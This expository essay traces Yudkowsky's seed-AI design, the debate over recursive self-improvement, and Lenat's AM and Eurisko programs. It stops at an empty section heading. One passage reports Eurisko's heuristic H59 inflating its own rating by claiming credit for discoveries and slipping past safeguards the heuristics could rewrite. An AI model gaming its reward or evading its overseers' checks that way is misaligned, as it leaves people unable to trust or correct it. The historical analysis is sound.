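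He explained what a modality should detect using the psychologist Roger Shepard's work on colour. The human eye has three kinds of colour receptor. The way natural surfaces reflect light varies along roughly five to seven dimensions, so three receptors can't tell all surfaces apart. But measurements under 622 conditions of weather and time of day showed that natural light varies along only three dimensions: bright to dim, yellow to blue, and red to green. Three receptors are therefore just enough to correct for changes in the light, so that an object looks the same colour from noon to sunset.

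Yudkowsky concluded that a modality should pick out the features that let the AI recognize the same thing as the same thing. A modality should let it recognize a tilted chess pawn as the same pawn, but recognizing two butterflies as the same kind of animal requires a concept, which the AI has to learn. A designer can use this test to judge features, but Part II doesn't list features for billiards or Go. Choosing them is harder because each feature must also work in reverse, as a controller.

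### Three requirements for a concept

A concept stores a similarity between experiences so that the AI can use it again. Its core is a "kernel", a stored pattern that works with the detectors and controllers of a modality. Yudkowsky set three requirements for the format of kernels. The AI must be able to apply a kernel to an image, both to test whether the image fits and to change the image so that it fits. The kernel must have enough internal structure to combine with others, as "triangular" combines with "light bulb". The AI must also be able to form new kernels from experience with a practical amount of computing.

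His simplest case is "red". The AI plays a game in which it must pick the object that opens a lock. The rule is that red objects work, but nobody tells the AI this. After some failures and successes, it has a record of which objects opened the lock. Their colours form a tighter cluster than the colours of all the objects on offer. The AI stores a kernel containing the name of the feature, colour, and the centre and spread of the cluster. To test a new object, the AI checks how close its colour is to the centre. To imagine a red ball, it loads the central colour into the colour controller.

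This method, "clustering on a single feature", meets all three requirements in a small way, but it can only learn concepts that a detector already almost reports. It can't detect that two features occur together when neither forms a cluster alone. Yudkowsky expected a good design to need a range of methods for forming concepts, and this is the only one he described in any detail.

Yudkowsky thought that having to meet all three requirements together multiplies their difficulties. An artificial neural network can learn to recognise red from examples, which covers learning and half of applying, but there is no obvious way to train it to make things red. If the programmers reward it for images that the recogniser scores as red, a flat red patch in the outline of a lemon may score higher than a red lemon that keeps its shading and texture. The network's knowledge also has no separate facets for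 another concept to use. A programmer could write a concept by hand with neatly separated facets, but then the AI hasn't learned it, and Yudkowsky expected such concepts to lack the richness that comes from messy experience.

The concept of "five" is a harder test. If the AI's modality has no built-in ability to count, the AI can't form the concept by focusing on one aspect of a group and ignoring the rest, which is how philosophers have traditionally explained abstraction, because it has no detector for number. In Yudkowsky's solution, the AI remembers one group of five things as its standard example. It then pairs the objects in a new group one-to-one with those in the example. If neither group has any objects left over, the new group has five members.

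Yudkowsky preferred this slow procedure to a built-in routine that can count to about four billion, because the AI can take the procedure apart and change it. If the AI allows leftover objects in the new group, it has a test for "five or more". If it allows them in the example instead, it has a test for "five or fewer". (Yudkowsky mistakenly swaps these two.) If it compares two new groups with each other, it has a test for "the same number". A built-in counter for billiard balls can't be changed in these ways, and it can't count groups of balls or the AI's own thoughts unless a programmer foresaw the need.

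The AI would learn the concept "five" through a series of "microtasks", small challenges in its simulated world. Fitting pegs into holes would teach it that one peg can't fill two holes, and then how to match two groups completely. In the last task, it would face a series of gates, each with four groups of billiard balls and a button beside each group. The button beside the group of five would always open the gate. Ten correct choices in a row would show that the AI had found the rule, since the odds of doing this by guessing are about one in a million.

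Yudkowsky recognized that if the AI takes about the same time to process each ball, it might learn the concept "things-it-takes-about-20-milliseconds-to-understand" and still pass. Psychologists had run into a similar problem with an experiment that seemed to show infants responding to number. The infants turned out to be responding to the total length of the objects' outlines. The AI would also need to understand buttons and groups before any microtask could teach it anything, so Yudkowsky proposed that the programmers write the first few concepts by hand as temporary scaffolding. For lack of space, he left out the step from "five" to "number", which he had earlier thought an AI would find extremely difficult without help.

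### Thoughts

A thought applies concepts from memory to a particular mental image. A simple example is saying "triangular light bulb" to oneself. Yudkowsky wrote that "modalities are wired; concepts are learned; thoughts are invented." The concepts in a thought must be able to combine, and the thought must specify which concept acts on which part of the image. People do this with grammar, but Yudkowsky thought an AI could do it without sentences and might learn human language much later, as an ordinary skill.

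The 2002 design split the origin of thoughts into suggestion and selection. Processes that suggest thoughts are called "sequiturs". One sequitur continually checks whether anything in the current image fits a stored concept and, if so, suggests "X is a Y". Other processes then check whether the suggestion matters, perhaps because the concept is rare, has been useful before, or bears on an open question. A suggestion that connects with nothing fades, while one that succeeds changes the image and moves the AI's attention, making "Why is X a Y?" a likely next thought. This question then attracts possible answers, much as a goal attracts actions.

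Beliefs take part in the same process. Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI that believes all red billiard balls are gigantic. Whenever it imagines a red ball, it should imagine a gigantic one. If it sees that a ball is red before it sees the size, it should expect the ball to be gigantic. If it sees a small red ball, it should notice the problem and trace it to the belief. If it only half trusts the belief, it should be equally doubtful about any conclusion it draws from that belief. He wanted these behaviors to distinguish an AI that has a belief from one that merely stores a sentence.

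To handle doubt properly, the AI has to remember where its uncertainty comes from. Suppose it is 50 per cent sure that an object is blue and 50 per cent sure that blue objects are large. If these doubts are independent, it should be 25 per cent sure that the object is large. If both claims follow from a single assumption that is 50 per cent likely, it should be 50 per cent sure. An AI that stored only the two percentages couldn't tell these cases apart.

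Yudkowsky left open which sequiturs the mind should have and how the selecting processes should score a suggestion. He acknowledged that a programmer would see an unlimited range of factors to consider, but advised the programmer not to panic, since evolution must have built up its repertoire a little at a time. An early AI could miss many obvious thoughts, he argued, as long as the ones it did have added up to general reasoning. That may be true, but it doesn't help a programmer decide which sequiturs to build first.

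In his reply to Yudkowsky, Houston asked why the discussion of thoughts didn't mention working memory, the small store that holds what a person is currently thinking about. He thought it matched Yudkowsky's description perfectly, since psychologists divide it into an inner voice and an inner sketchpad. A builder would need to know how much such a store holds and how long an image lasts in it, and research on working memory was an obvious place to look. Houston also disputed the claim that human cognition is serial overall, saying it was parallel at every level apart from a few bottlenecks such as speech. This objection matters less for the design, because Yudkowsky regarded thinking one thought at a time as a human habit that an advanced AI might drop.

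### Deliberation and the four bindings

Deliberation strings thoughts together to solve a problem. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI designing a bicycle starts from "good transport" and works down through "fast propulsion", "pushing on the ground" and "wheel" to spokes and tyres that it can specify directly. He wanted nearly all deliberation to come from thought-level processes rather than a fixed planning routine, so that an AI that got stuck could put a question aside and carry on.

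Yudkowsky expected that a deliberating AI given the sentence "This sentence is false" would probably go round in circles at first. If it could also observe its own thoughts, it might notice the repetition, think about it, and work out that the loop never ends. He added that "we won't know whether it really works this way until we try it."

He wanted a way to judge how good a mind's model of the world is, and distinguished four increasingly strong connections between model and world, which he called bindings. An AI that plays billiards can illustrate them.

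- A sensory binding means that something in the model corresponds to something in the world. The AI's record of a ball's position matches where the ball is.
- A predictive binding means that the AI can use the model to foresee what it will perceive. It knows where a moving ball will be a moment later.
- A decisive binding means that the AI can predict the results of several available actions and choose the best. Given twenty possible shots, it works out what each would do and picks one.
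- A manipulative binding means that the AI can start from a result it wants and invent a series of actions that leads there, including actions on nobody's list.

A claim of sensory binding alone is easy to abuse. Programmers can call a piece of data "hamburger" and convince themselves that the program knows about hamburgers, when the connection exists only in their own minds. Successful prediction is harder to fake than sensory binding, and successful action is harder to fake than prediction.

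The AI has to move from deciding to manipulating when there are too many choices to try each one. It can try out twenty shots in its imagination, but a string of seven lower-case letters has 26^7 possibilities, about eight billion, and the angle of a shot can vary continuously. The AI then has to work backwards from the goal, using beliefs about what causes what. A belief that two things usually happen together is enough for prediction but not for planning, because a hidden third event may cause both, in which case producing one won't bring about the other.

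To say which result the AI wants, Yudkowsky used the standard definition from decision theory. If V(E) is the value that an event E has for its own sake, and P(F | E) is the probability that E will lead to a later event F, then

total value of E = V(E) + the sum of P(F | E) × V(F) over all later events F.

A subgoal is a shortcut in this sum. If B nearly always leads to something valuable, the AI can aim for B without working through the whole chain each time, but it must drop the shortcut when B doesn't lead there. Yudkowsky set aside the question of where V comes from, which he had discussed at length in his work on the AI's morality.

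### What could a programmer have built?

Yudkowsky used "constructive account" to mean a description complete enough to build from. The three requirements are what he said a constructive account of concepts would have to supply. Part II explains why they are hard to meet and gives one easy case that meets them, but it contains no general format for kernels, no program code, and no results from a running system.

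A competent programmer in 2002 could still have started building this design. The simulated billiard table and a modality that reads the balls' size, colour and speed from its data would not have been especially hard to write. Yudkowsky specified the game with the lock and the method of clustering on a single feature almost completely. The finished program could have learned "red" and "gigantic" by playing, recognised new examples, and imagined a gigantic red ball. With more work, the programmer could have written a loop in which some routines suggest thoughts and others score them, and checked the behaviour of the belief about red balls against Yudkowsky's list.

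After that the programmer would have had to invent the missing parts. The procedure for "five" is precise enough to write by hand. Its basic operations, which match objects between two groups, already existed in Copycat, a program by Melanie Mitchell and Hofstadter that solves analogies between strings of letters. But Copycat's concepts were all built in, and a hand-written "five" would be the kind of content Yudkowsky wanted to avoid. He needed the AI to discover the procedure, and his account of the microtasks describes what the AI would be taught but not how it would learn. *Light bulb* and *triangular* were much further from being implementable. A later reader also had to "figure out just what that means" for the codic modality, the most ambitious of the three, in the post *Sensory modality for code*. The post begins with a different modality in another simple setting, a camera system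 that tracks the ball and the players in robot soccer.

By 2002 Yudkowsky had considerably narrowed the problem that Matt Gingell raised in 1999, of how a program could come to understand itself. He replaced "understanding" with the definite question of which format for a concept lets a machine learn it, combine it with other concepts, and use it to recognise and imagine things. A researcher could work on that question and tell good answers from bad ones in a small world of billiard balls.

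The theory as a whole would have been much harder to test. A modality's features have to suit the concepts the AI forms from them, and the concepts have to suit the thoughts, so a fault at one level might show up only two levels higher. Yudkowsky also insisted that the five levels had to be the right ones, with the right modalities and concepts. If a team had built five levels and the result couldn't think, the team could always have concluded that it had chosen the wrong ones.

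## How would understanding its own code let an AI improve itself?

In Part III of "Levels of Organization", Yudkowsky assumes that programmers have already built a mind on his five levels, probably a weak one, and considers what it could do with access to its own code. The mind would need to know something about how it works to make even one useful change. Whether its improvement then accelerated would depend on how many further changes each change made possible.

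### When an AI may say "I"

Yudkowsky had introduced the subject at the end of Part II with an imaginary AI called Aisa. Programmers can easily give a program data labelled "Aisa", but the label means no more to the program than "hamburger" does. He used the four bindings to work out what the program would have to do for the name to refer to anything.

Aisa solves problems with heuristics, or rules of thumb. At first it only detects that it has used one. After enough cases, it notices when it tends to use a heuristic and what results tend to follow, so it can predict when it will use that heuristic again and how well it will work. Then it starts to act on what it has learned. For example, it observes that one of its processes produces a useful kind of thought when given extra computing time, and from then on it gives the process extra time whenever that kind of thought would help. Aisa now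 uses its model of itself to control its own behavior, which is a manipulative binding. Yudkowsky thought this was enough to make "Aisa is using heuristic X" a meaningful statement.

Aisa makes a stronger claim if it says "I am using heuristic X". Yudkowsky quoted from memory a remark by Douglas Lenat that Cyc knows there is a thing called Cyc, and that Cyc is a computer, but doesn't know that it is Cyc. Yudkowsky's own account of when an AI can legitimately say "I" depends on planning. Aisa might use a model of a similar AI, Aileen, to predict that Aileen will use heuristic X, but it can decide whether to use the heuristic itself. A plan with three steps also makes sense only if Aisa expects its future self to carry out the later steps. Once these differences affect how Aisa reasons, it can legitimately say "I". Yudkowsky added that this settled nothing about consciousness or about whether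 Aisa would count as a person.

In the example, Aisa moves computing time between processes that programmers wrote, which it could do without reading any code or knowing how the processes work. To improve the processes themselves, it would have to connect what it observes about its thinking to the code that produces that thinking.

### A sense for code

The codic modality, which would let the AI perceive code directly, is supposed to make that connection easier. Yudkowsky wanted it to cover four kinds of code: a simplified language for teaching the AI basic ideas, the languages its thought processes use, the language the programmers used to write its code level, and the machine instructions of its hardware.

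Yudkowsky thought this built-in sense might let an AI beat people at programming while its general intelligence was still below theirs. "An AI is native to the world of programming, and a human is not," he wrote. It could also run simple thoughts at enormous speed and never get bored. It could observe how it forms a concept or why a thought occurred to it, which people can't do. And it could add hardware. Over five million years, the front part of the human brain grew to about six times the size expected for a primate. Computing power that doubles every 18 months grows sixfold in 3.9 years, though he granted that intelligence depends more on software than on hardware.

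Yudkowsky's precedent was the optimising compiler, which makes a program run faster while translating it into machine instructions. A skilled person can still beat the compiler on a short stretch of code, but the compiler works through every line equally thoroughly, so programmers now leave nearly all of this work to it. Yudkowsky thought a seed AI could be as thorough at higher levels of its own design. The compiler has an easier job, because a better version of a program is one that runs faster and behaves the same way. An AI trying to improve how it forms concepts has no such simple rule for what counts as better.

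### Weak and strong self-improvement

Yudkowsky believed that no known natural process improves itself the way a seed AI would. He distinguished the improver from the material it works on. In a weakly self-improving process, the material builds on itself but the improver stays about the same. Human knowledge grows faster and faster because learning one thing makes it easier to learn the next, but the brains that do the learning have hardly changed. Evolution is also weakly self-improving, because it produced increasingly intelligent ancestors of humans without getting any better at producing them.

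A strongly self-improving process, such as a seed AI, also changes the improver.

Yudkowsky expected an intelligent improver to find changes that evolution couldn't. Evolution "never refactors its code", meaning it doesn't reorganise a design that already works. DNA's 64 three-letter "words" stand for only 20 protein building blocks and a stop signal. Evolution could in principle give one of the spare words to a new building block, but that would alter nearly every protein in the body unless millions of other changes happened at once. Programmers make coordinated changes all the time, and an AI that understood its own design could do the same.

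He called the start of this process "self-encapsulation". Suppose an AI rewrites the routine that finds relevant memories, making it partly responsible for how that routine works. If the programmers later make the AI better at analysing algorithms, the AI can use that skill to improve the routine again without their help. A component that only the programmers have worked on doesn't get this second improvement. The effect is slight at first because it depends on how much of itself the AI has already rewritten, and a second round of improvements doesn't guarantee a third.

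Yudkowsky thought that an AI would have to be more advanced to make deeper changes to itself. It could use its skills to add to its expertise fairly early on, but it would have to develop further before it could improve its basic mental talents, and further still before it could rework the subsystems that produce them.

Yudkowsky warned against predicting a growth curve from the history of human knowledge. Human knowledge grew from a strong intelligence that stayed constant, whereas a seed AI would start with a very weak one that changes. Its progress might be slower than exponential early on and faster later. At first the programmers would do almost all the improving, so he called recursive self-improvement "not a cheap way to achieve AI". True recursive self-improvement would begin only after the AI had significant general intelligence and a good grasp of how its own parts work together.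 In 1998 and 1999 he had relied on self-improvement much earlier in the process.

### The stages of self-improvement

Yudkowsky called the stages "epochs". He listed them separately for different abilities because an AI could be advanced in one and backward in another, so the rows below don't have to coincide.

| Stage | Understanding code | Improving itself | Share of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
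| 1 | Rewrites code without changing the method it uses | Applies a fixed set of routines until they find nothing more to do | Adds nothing beyond what an ordinary optimising compiler does |
| 2 | Recognises the simple purpose behind a piece of code | Searches for changes, but each small extra gain costs exponentially more computing power | Improves a few components, too little to speed up the project |
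| 3 | Links a measure of usefulness, such as how quickly a concept comes to mind, to the methods responsible, and can invent new ones | Sees more small improvements than it has time to make, but needs programmers to open up new kinds | Does much of the work, while the programmers supply nearly all the creativity |
| 4 | Links its idea of intelligence to its own thinking and code, and can add a new mental process | Sometimes becomes smart enough to see new kinds of improvement by itself | Makes the same kinds of improvement as the programmers, who are still better at it or have more time |

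Yudkowsky's example of recognising a purpose was the stack, a store of data from which a program always takes the newest item. A programmer can keep the items side by side in memory or link them in a chain. The two versions look different as code, and the AI would have to work out for itself what they have in common. He said even this was beyond the AI of 2002. He also pointed out that an AI able to invent new methods might still invent bad ones.

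Another list covered overall intelligence, from "tool-level" programs through "prehuman" minds to "infrahuman" ones, which have the same basic character as human minds but are much weaker. People would test whether an AI had become infrahuman by talking to it and seeing if they recognised it as a mind.

All the lists stop before the AI catches up with people, a gap Yudkowsky pointed out. In the next stage, the AI would do as much of the improving as the programmers, then more, and eventually it would continue without them. Yudkowsky discussed this subject even though he said AI researchers generally treated it as taboo. He thought an AI was unlikely to reach the human level and stay there, because that would require every route to further improvement to close at exactly the point human evolution happened to have reached.

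This is a good argument against a fixed ceiling at the human level, but a slowdown there wouldn't have to be a coincidence. Human programmers would do most of the work to get the AI that far, and they would contribute less and less once the AI was better at the job than they were.

### Does one improvement lead to the next?

Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to climbing a ladder. On each rung the AI can see some new possible improvements, which may or may not be enough to get it to the next rung. He also compared it to a line of dominoes, where a small push may topple one or all of them. He gave no numbers for either comparison, but a simple sum can illustrate the idea.

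Suppose that each improvement triggers k further improvements on average, all of the same size, and that k never changes. The first improvement leads to k more, those lead to k², and so on. If k is below 1, the total is

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k).

At k = 0.5 the total is 2, so the AI ends up with twice the original improvement. At k = 0.9 it is 10. If k is 1 or more, the total has no limit. In the table, the original improvement counts as the first round.

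| k | Total after 10 rounds | Total after 50 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 50 | None |
| 1.1 | 15.9 | 1,164 | None |

These figures only illustrate the argument. Nobody had measured k for any program, and Yudkowsky wrote that "we have no idea where the point of open-ended self-improvement is located". The calculation does show that an AI could improve itself recursively and still gain very little, and that a small difference in k can have a large effect. After ten rounds, an AI with a k of 1.1 is between two and three times as far along as one with a k of 0.9. After fifty rounds, it is more than a hundred times as far.

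In practice, k would change as the AI developed. The AI would probably make the easiest improvements first, which would lower k, but its growing intelligence would help it find more improvements, which would raise k. The disagreement about seed AI is largely about which effect would be stronger.

The letter k comes from nuclear physics, where it stands for the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) used it to explain the problem. In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago raised k to 1.0006 in a pile of uranium and graphite bricks, and the neutron output doubled every two minutes. This was slow for a chain reaction because a small share of the neutrons came out late. With the same k and no late neutrons, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. For an AI, too, knowing that k was above 1 would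 not be enough to work out the speed of improvement without also knowing how long each round took.

Yudkowsky insisted that he was not arguing by analogy, since uranium isn't intelligent. He was more interested in Fermi's understanding of how uranium atoms behave, which had let Fermi calculate that the reaction would start to sustain itself between the 56th and 57th layers of bricks. Nobody had a comparable understanding of how hard it is to improve a mind.

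### What would the AI count as better?

The sum assumes that the AI can tell an improvement from any other change. Emlyn O'Regan, the reader who had asked in June 1999 whether the AI would need a simulated world, questioned this about a month later. He accepted that code would be the core of the AI's environment. But an AI that optimises itself needs a definition of "optimal", and he thought this had to come from outside the code. Optimising your code to get better at optimising your code seemed to him to have "an unfortunately circular and empty feel".

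Yudkowsky replied on 1 July that the AI would have separate parts for tasks such as analysing causes and combining designs, rather than one big ability called "optimising code". Each part would face smaller problems on which it could visibly do better or worse. He pointed to Lenat's program Eurisko, whose heuristics could also revise heuristics. For example, applying "examine nearby cases" to "investigate extreme cases" gives "investigate cases close to extremes", a specific new rule that can be tested. He also claimed that the AI would need no other kinds of problem, because the work of improving itself would be varied enough, though other environments might give it useful analogies.

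The part about smaller problems reasonably answers the charge of emptiness. The final claim is weaker, and Eurisko counts against it. Yudkowsky himself wrote in the same message that Eurisko avoided going round in circles because its heuristics were also applied to "all sorts of other problems". His later plans came closer to what O'Regan had asked for. In the 2001 milestones, the AI would learn its first concepts in small simulated worlds, and in the 2002 paper Yudkowsky expected programmers to supply the standards a young AI would use to judge changes to its parts.

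It is unclear what happens when the AI outgrows those standards. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, argued that no change is strictly an improvement, because every gain brings a loss somewhere else. If one version of the AI is better at chess and another at poker, it isn't obvious which is more intelligent. The AI would also have to test versions smarter than itself, and nobody knew how to test for intelligence above one's own level.

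This difficulty is real, but it varies a lot between subjects. A weak chess player can find out which of two strong programs is better by letting them play each other. An AI could similarly judge its successors on problems with clear results, such as those in games, much of mathematics and making programs run faster. It would have much more trouble judging whether a successor had better ideas about which problems to work on.

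### Can a mind understand itself?

Yampolskiy also doubted that any mind could understand itself well enough to begin improving itself. A squirrel, for example, isn't clever enough to understand how a squirrel's brain works. A cleverer mind is also more complicated, so it may always be too complicated to understand itself, and an AI that understood itself at first could lose that understanding as it grew. Yampolskiy called this the "Munchausen obstacle", after the fictional baron who pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair. He also argued that a complete working model of the AI would fill all of its memory and leave no room for the results, and that the AI would have to model any memory it added.

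The memory problem rules out only a complete simulation. Aisa models a few useful facts about its own thinking, and human programmers improve large programs without holding every line in their heads. The Munchausen obstacle is more serious for Yudkowsky's design than for most. He expected a young AI to understand only small parts of itself, but he also believed that the parts of a mind depend heavily on one another, so an AI that understood each part separately might still not see why they work together.

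Yampolskiy tried to prove that deliberate recursive self-improvement is impossible. In his argument, a program that can't solve a certain problem rewrites itself and then solves it. The rewriting was a step towards the solution, so the program could solve the problem after all, which contradicts the starting assumption. But the same reasoning would show that no student can learn to solve a problem that is too hard for her today. The contradiction disappears if "can solve" means what the program can do before it makes any changes.

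Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, asked more generally whether there is a level of learning ability, which he called "universality", that lets a program improve itself without limit. Many researchers thought there wasn't, and called the belief in such a machine the "bootstrap fallacy". Every program that was supposed to keep improving itself had eventually stopped improving. Hall gave two further arguments for their view. The first is that chimpanzees can learn, but will never build an AI as clever as a chimpanzee, however long they work on it. The second is that a learner needs built-in assumptions about what it will meet. Strong assumptions make learning fast but limit what it can learn, while a learner with weak assumptions can't handle problems of any significant size.

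Hall nevertheless concluded that universality was possible. Evolution searches for new designs much as those programs did and should have got stuck at single-celled life, but it kept going. He found the argument from science most convincing. Individual scientists forget things, get set in their ways and die, but science carries on, and Hall saw no upper limit to what it could learn. If people can build one AI with human-level intelligence, they can build a scientific community of them, and that community would be universal.

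Hall gives a good reason to think that a community of AIs could keep learning, but he doesn't show that the AIs would keep finding ways to become more intelligent, which Yudkowsky's case needed. Yudkowsky himself used science as an example of weak self-improvement, because it adds to knowledge while scientists' brains stay the same.

Hall also expected any takeoff to be slower than others feared. He thought the feedback could become unlimited only after there was a community of AIs, each at the level of a research scientist. Even with a complete theory of the mind, programmers would need years to turn it into working software, and the early versions would be full of bugs. He predicted that the first human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers", because programs that write programs were among the least developed parts of AI.

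### The returns on intelligence

Even an AI that could understand itself and recognise an improvement might gain less from each round than from the one before. Yampolskiy gave the example of a program that speeds up other programs. Run on its own code, it might become 20 per cent faster on the first pass and 3 per cent faster on the second, and after a few more passes there would be nothing left to gain. The second gain is 15 per cent of the first, so k in the simple sum is about 0.15. He knew of no working program that improved itself recursively.

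Yampolskiy also discussed limits that no amount of intelligence can overcome. Physics limits how much a given amount of matter can compute. Some problems have no solution, and others, such as checkers, already have a perfect one. But he thought present machines were probably very far from the physical limits. Such limits would eventually stop an AI from improving, but we can infer little from them about whether it could get well past human ability first.

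In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky restated the problem as one of investment. An AI does mental work to become more intelligent, which increases its capacity for mental work. He called the size of this gain the return on cognitive reinvestment and sketched three possibilities.

In the "intelligence fizzle", returns grow only with the logarithm of the work. Using base-10 logarithms, an AI that puts in a million units of work gets back 6. If it adds those 6 units to the original million and tries again, it gets back 6.000003, so improvement stops almost at once.

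In the "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1, roughly as it has been for the world economy. AIs gradually take over more of the world's mental work and growth speeds up, but no single AI contributes more than a tiny part of the progress. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Robin Hanson, though Hanson had not confirmed that the description was fair.

In the "intelligence explosion", which Yudkowsky favoured, k is well above 1 and each round is short. He argued from prehistory that better brains had not become drastically harder to find, since evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as from the ape-like *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. People then invented farming, science and computers, but unlike an AI, they could not use any of these gains to improve their own brains. Yudkowsky admitted that his short version of the prehistory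 was "incredibly oversimplified". His evidence also concerns evolution, a process that stayed the same while it improved brains. At most it shows that the next step up in intelligence didn't get much harder for evolution over that stretch, which makes a fizzle less likely but doesn't give a value for k.

Yudkowsky was just as uncertain about where the process could start. He thought an AI would need far less ability than the machine Good had imagined, which surpasses people at everything. His lower bound was an improved optimising compiler, his upper bound was the equivalent of many copies of the mathematician John von Neumann thinking at high speed, and his best guess was somewhere in the middle. But he allowed that an AI might be useless at improving itself until it could do computer science as well as people can, just as mice would probably do no better than chance at redesigning mice.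 Programmers would then have to bring the AI to that level themselves.

Yudkowsky proposed that each side in the debate write its view as a set of growth curves and say which historical facts would rule out which curves. Researchers could then compare the views in a common format and, if all went well, work out probabilities. He presented this as an open problem. His theory of seed AI had reached its fullest form eleven years earlier, but he was still asking for a way to estimate the number it depended on.

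In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) roughly estimated a related quantity. They calculated that AI progress would speed up without additional people or computing power if each one-point rise on an index of AI ability made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They put the actual figure at about 9 per cent since the arrival of coding agents, which are AI programs that write software. Hall had expected programming to come later. The estimate depends on patchy data about how much these agents help engineers, and Cunningham and colleagues saw signs that the figure was rising. It can't be used as a value for k, because in their model progress below the threshold slows but need not stop, whereas in the simple sum a k below 1 sets a fixed limit.

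## Had any program improved itself, and could proof replace understanding?

In 2001 the best example of a program that had improved itself was Eurisko, which Douglas Lenat had built at Stanford University almost twenty years earlier. He designed it to discover new ideas and to rewrite the rules it used to discover them. Yudkowsky treated it as a model for the first stage of a seed AI. Meanwhile, Marcus Hutter and Jürgen Schmidhuber were developing mathematical theories of intelligent machines. In Schmidhuber's theory, the machine would change its code only after proving that the change would help.

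### AM

Eurisko grew out of AM, the program Lenat wrote for his doctorate, which explored elementary mathematics. Lenat (1979), in *AM article for AI Handbook*, explained that AM started with 115 concepts, mostly from set theory. Each was a record with slots for its definition, examples and so on. About 250 heuristics proposed tasks, such as generalising a concept that had very few examples. A heuristic had to attach reasons to each task it proposed. AM used these reasons to rate the tasks and worked on the highest-rated one.

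In one run, AM defined the divisors of a number and then looked for numbers with very few of them. It found 24 numbers with exactly two divisors and 11 with exactly three. All 11 were squares of numbers with exactly two divisors, so AM raised its ratings for the concepts involved. The person watching then renamed the numbers with two divisors "Primes".

Within a couple of hours AM had defined about 300 concepts, half of them well known to mathematicians. According to Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, the share of good concepts then fell from 62.5 per cent to under 10 per cent, and AM began defining things like numbers that are both odd and even. Lenat concluded that heuristics written for sets didn't suit numbers, and that AM needed to be able to write new ones.

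Other researchers questioned how much AM had done by itself. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used AM to illustrate a wider complaint, that AI researchers built impressive programs without clearly stating the theory behind them. They found AM's techniques "somewhat obscure". Lenat agreed with the wider complaint and admitted some sloppiness. For example, his thesis listed 243 heuristics, but in the code he had merged them into about 150, some very large.

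Haase partly rebuilt AM in *Discovery Systems* (1987) and found a problem in its most important step, from sets to numbers. One procedure replaced every item in a list with the same symbol, so that any two lists of equal length became identical. Lenat named the resulting lists "Numbers". But the procedure could succeed only once, because it recognised only a few built-in patterns and couldn't work on its own output. A program can't keep improving itself if many of its steps work only once.

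Dietterich (1987), in *Lenat's AM program*, complained that nobody had rigorously tested any of Lenat's three different explanations of AM's success and failure. He suspected that AM's basic operations produced a lot of interesting mathematics regardless of what guided them. Weimin Shen, a student, had already applied a set of operations by brute force and rediscovered many of AM's concepts, from addition to logarithms. Researchers can now study the original source code of AM and EURISKO, which White_Flame, in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, reported finding in Stanford's archived files in 2023.

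### Eurisko

Lenat designed Eurisko to store each heuristic as a record like any other concept, so that heuristics could work on heuristics. In *EURISKO* (1983), he blamed the terrible early results on the format of the heuristics. Each consisted mainly of two large blocks of code, sometimes over a page long, and small changes to them almost always produced nonsense. Over six years he split the blocks into dozens of specialised slots, and the average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3. A small change then often produced a sensible new rule.

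One heuristic, H12, had worked many times, so another heuristic led Eurisko to generalise it by changing an "and" in its conditions to "or". The new version's conditions were met much more often, but it wasn't useful any more often. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake. One that survived prohibited replacing "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions. This rule slightly changed how Eurisko modified its heuristics, so it counts as recursive self-improvement on a very small scale.

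Eurisko's most famous success was in Traveller, a war game in which each player spends a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of spaceships. Lenat, who had never played it, entered 146 concepts from the rules. Eurisko then simulated about 10,000 battles and derived design rules from the differences between winning and losing fleets.

Most players at the 1981 national tournament entered fleets of about 20 large ships with huge guns. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, mostly slow and heavily armoured with many small weapons. In a typical battle, Eurisko had 81 ships left after the first exchange of fire and its opponent had 15. After four exchanges, Eurisko had 46 and its opponent had 1. Eurisko won the tournament. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and Eurisko won again with a fleet of mostly fast, unarmoured ships. According to Lenat, as reported by Johnson, the organisers then said they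 would end the tournaments if he entered and won a third time.

Eurisko was exploiting loopholes in the rules and had learned little about naval warfare. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, still enough to run the ship. Lenat also helped a lot. After every 12 hours or so of computing time, he went through the results, deleted rules he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. He credited himself with 60 per cent of the victory and Eurisko with 40 per cent, and thought that neither could have won alone.

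Eurisko rated its heuristics by how useful they had been, and one called H59 quickly reached 999, nearly the highest rating possible. Lenat couldn't see why at first. Eventually he found that whenever Eurisko made a valuable conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. This kind of cheating was hard to stop because the heuristics could change any safeguard he added to the code. He finally put a small part of the program where the heuristics couldn't change it.

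Lenat had also wanted Eurisko to rewrite its control code, which chose what to work on next, but these changes "always resulted in bugs". In mathematics, the program considered a thousand new concepts in about 500 hours and kept 200. These included 11 valuable heuristics, but none of these was a powerful rule specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat thought this might be because mathematicians had already explored the area thoroughly, or because he had organised Eurisko's mathematical knowledge too rigidly.

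By 1987 Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum had another explanation. In a passage that Dietterich quotes, they said that such programs needed "a massive fraction of consensus reality" from the start. By then Lenat was trying to supply that knowledge through Cyc.

Yudkowsky rejected Cyc but kept Eurisko as his precedent for heuristics that revise heuristics, and H12 supports him. His own example, the rule about cases close to extremes, fits the record less well. Eurisko did have a rule favouring "nearly—but not quite—extreme" designs, but Lenat said the program had derived it from simulated battles, not from other heuristics.

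There is also little evidence that rules rewriting rules could take an AI far alone. Eurisko did best where it could test its ideas in a simulation and Lenat was there to weed out the bad ones. He had also done most of the work of finding a format in which small changes made sense.

### Keeping a change only while it pays

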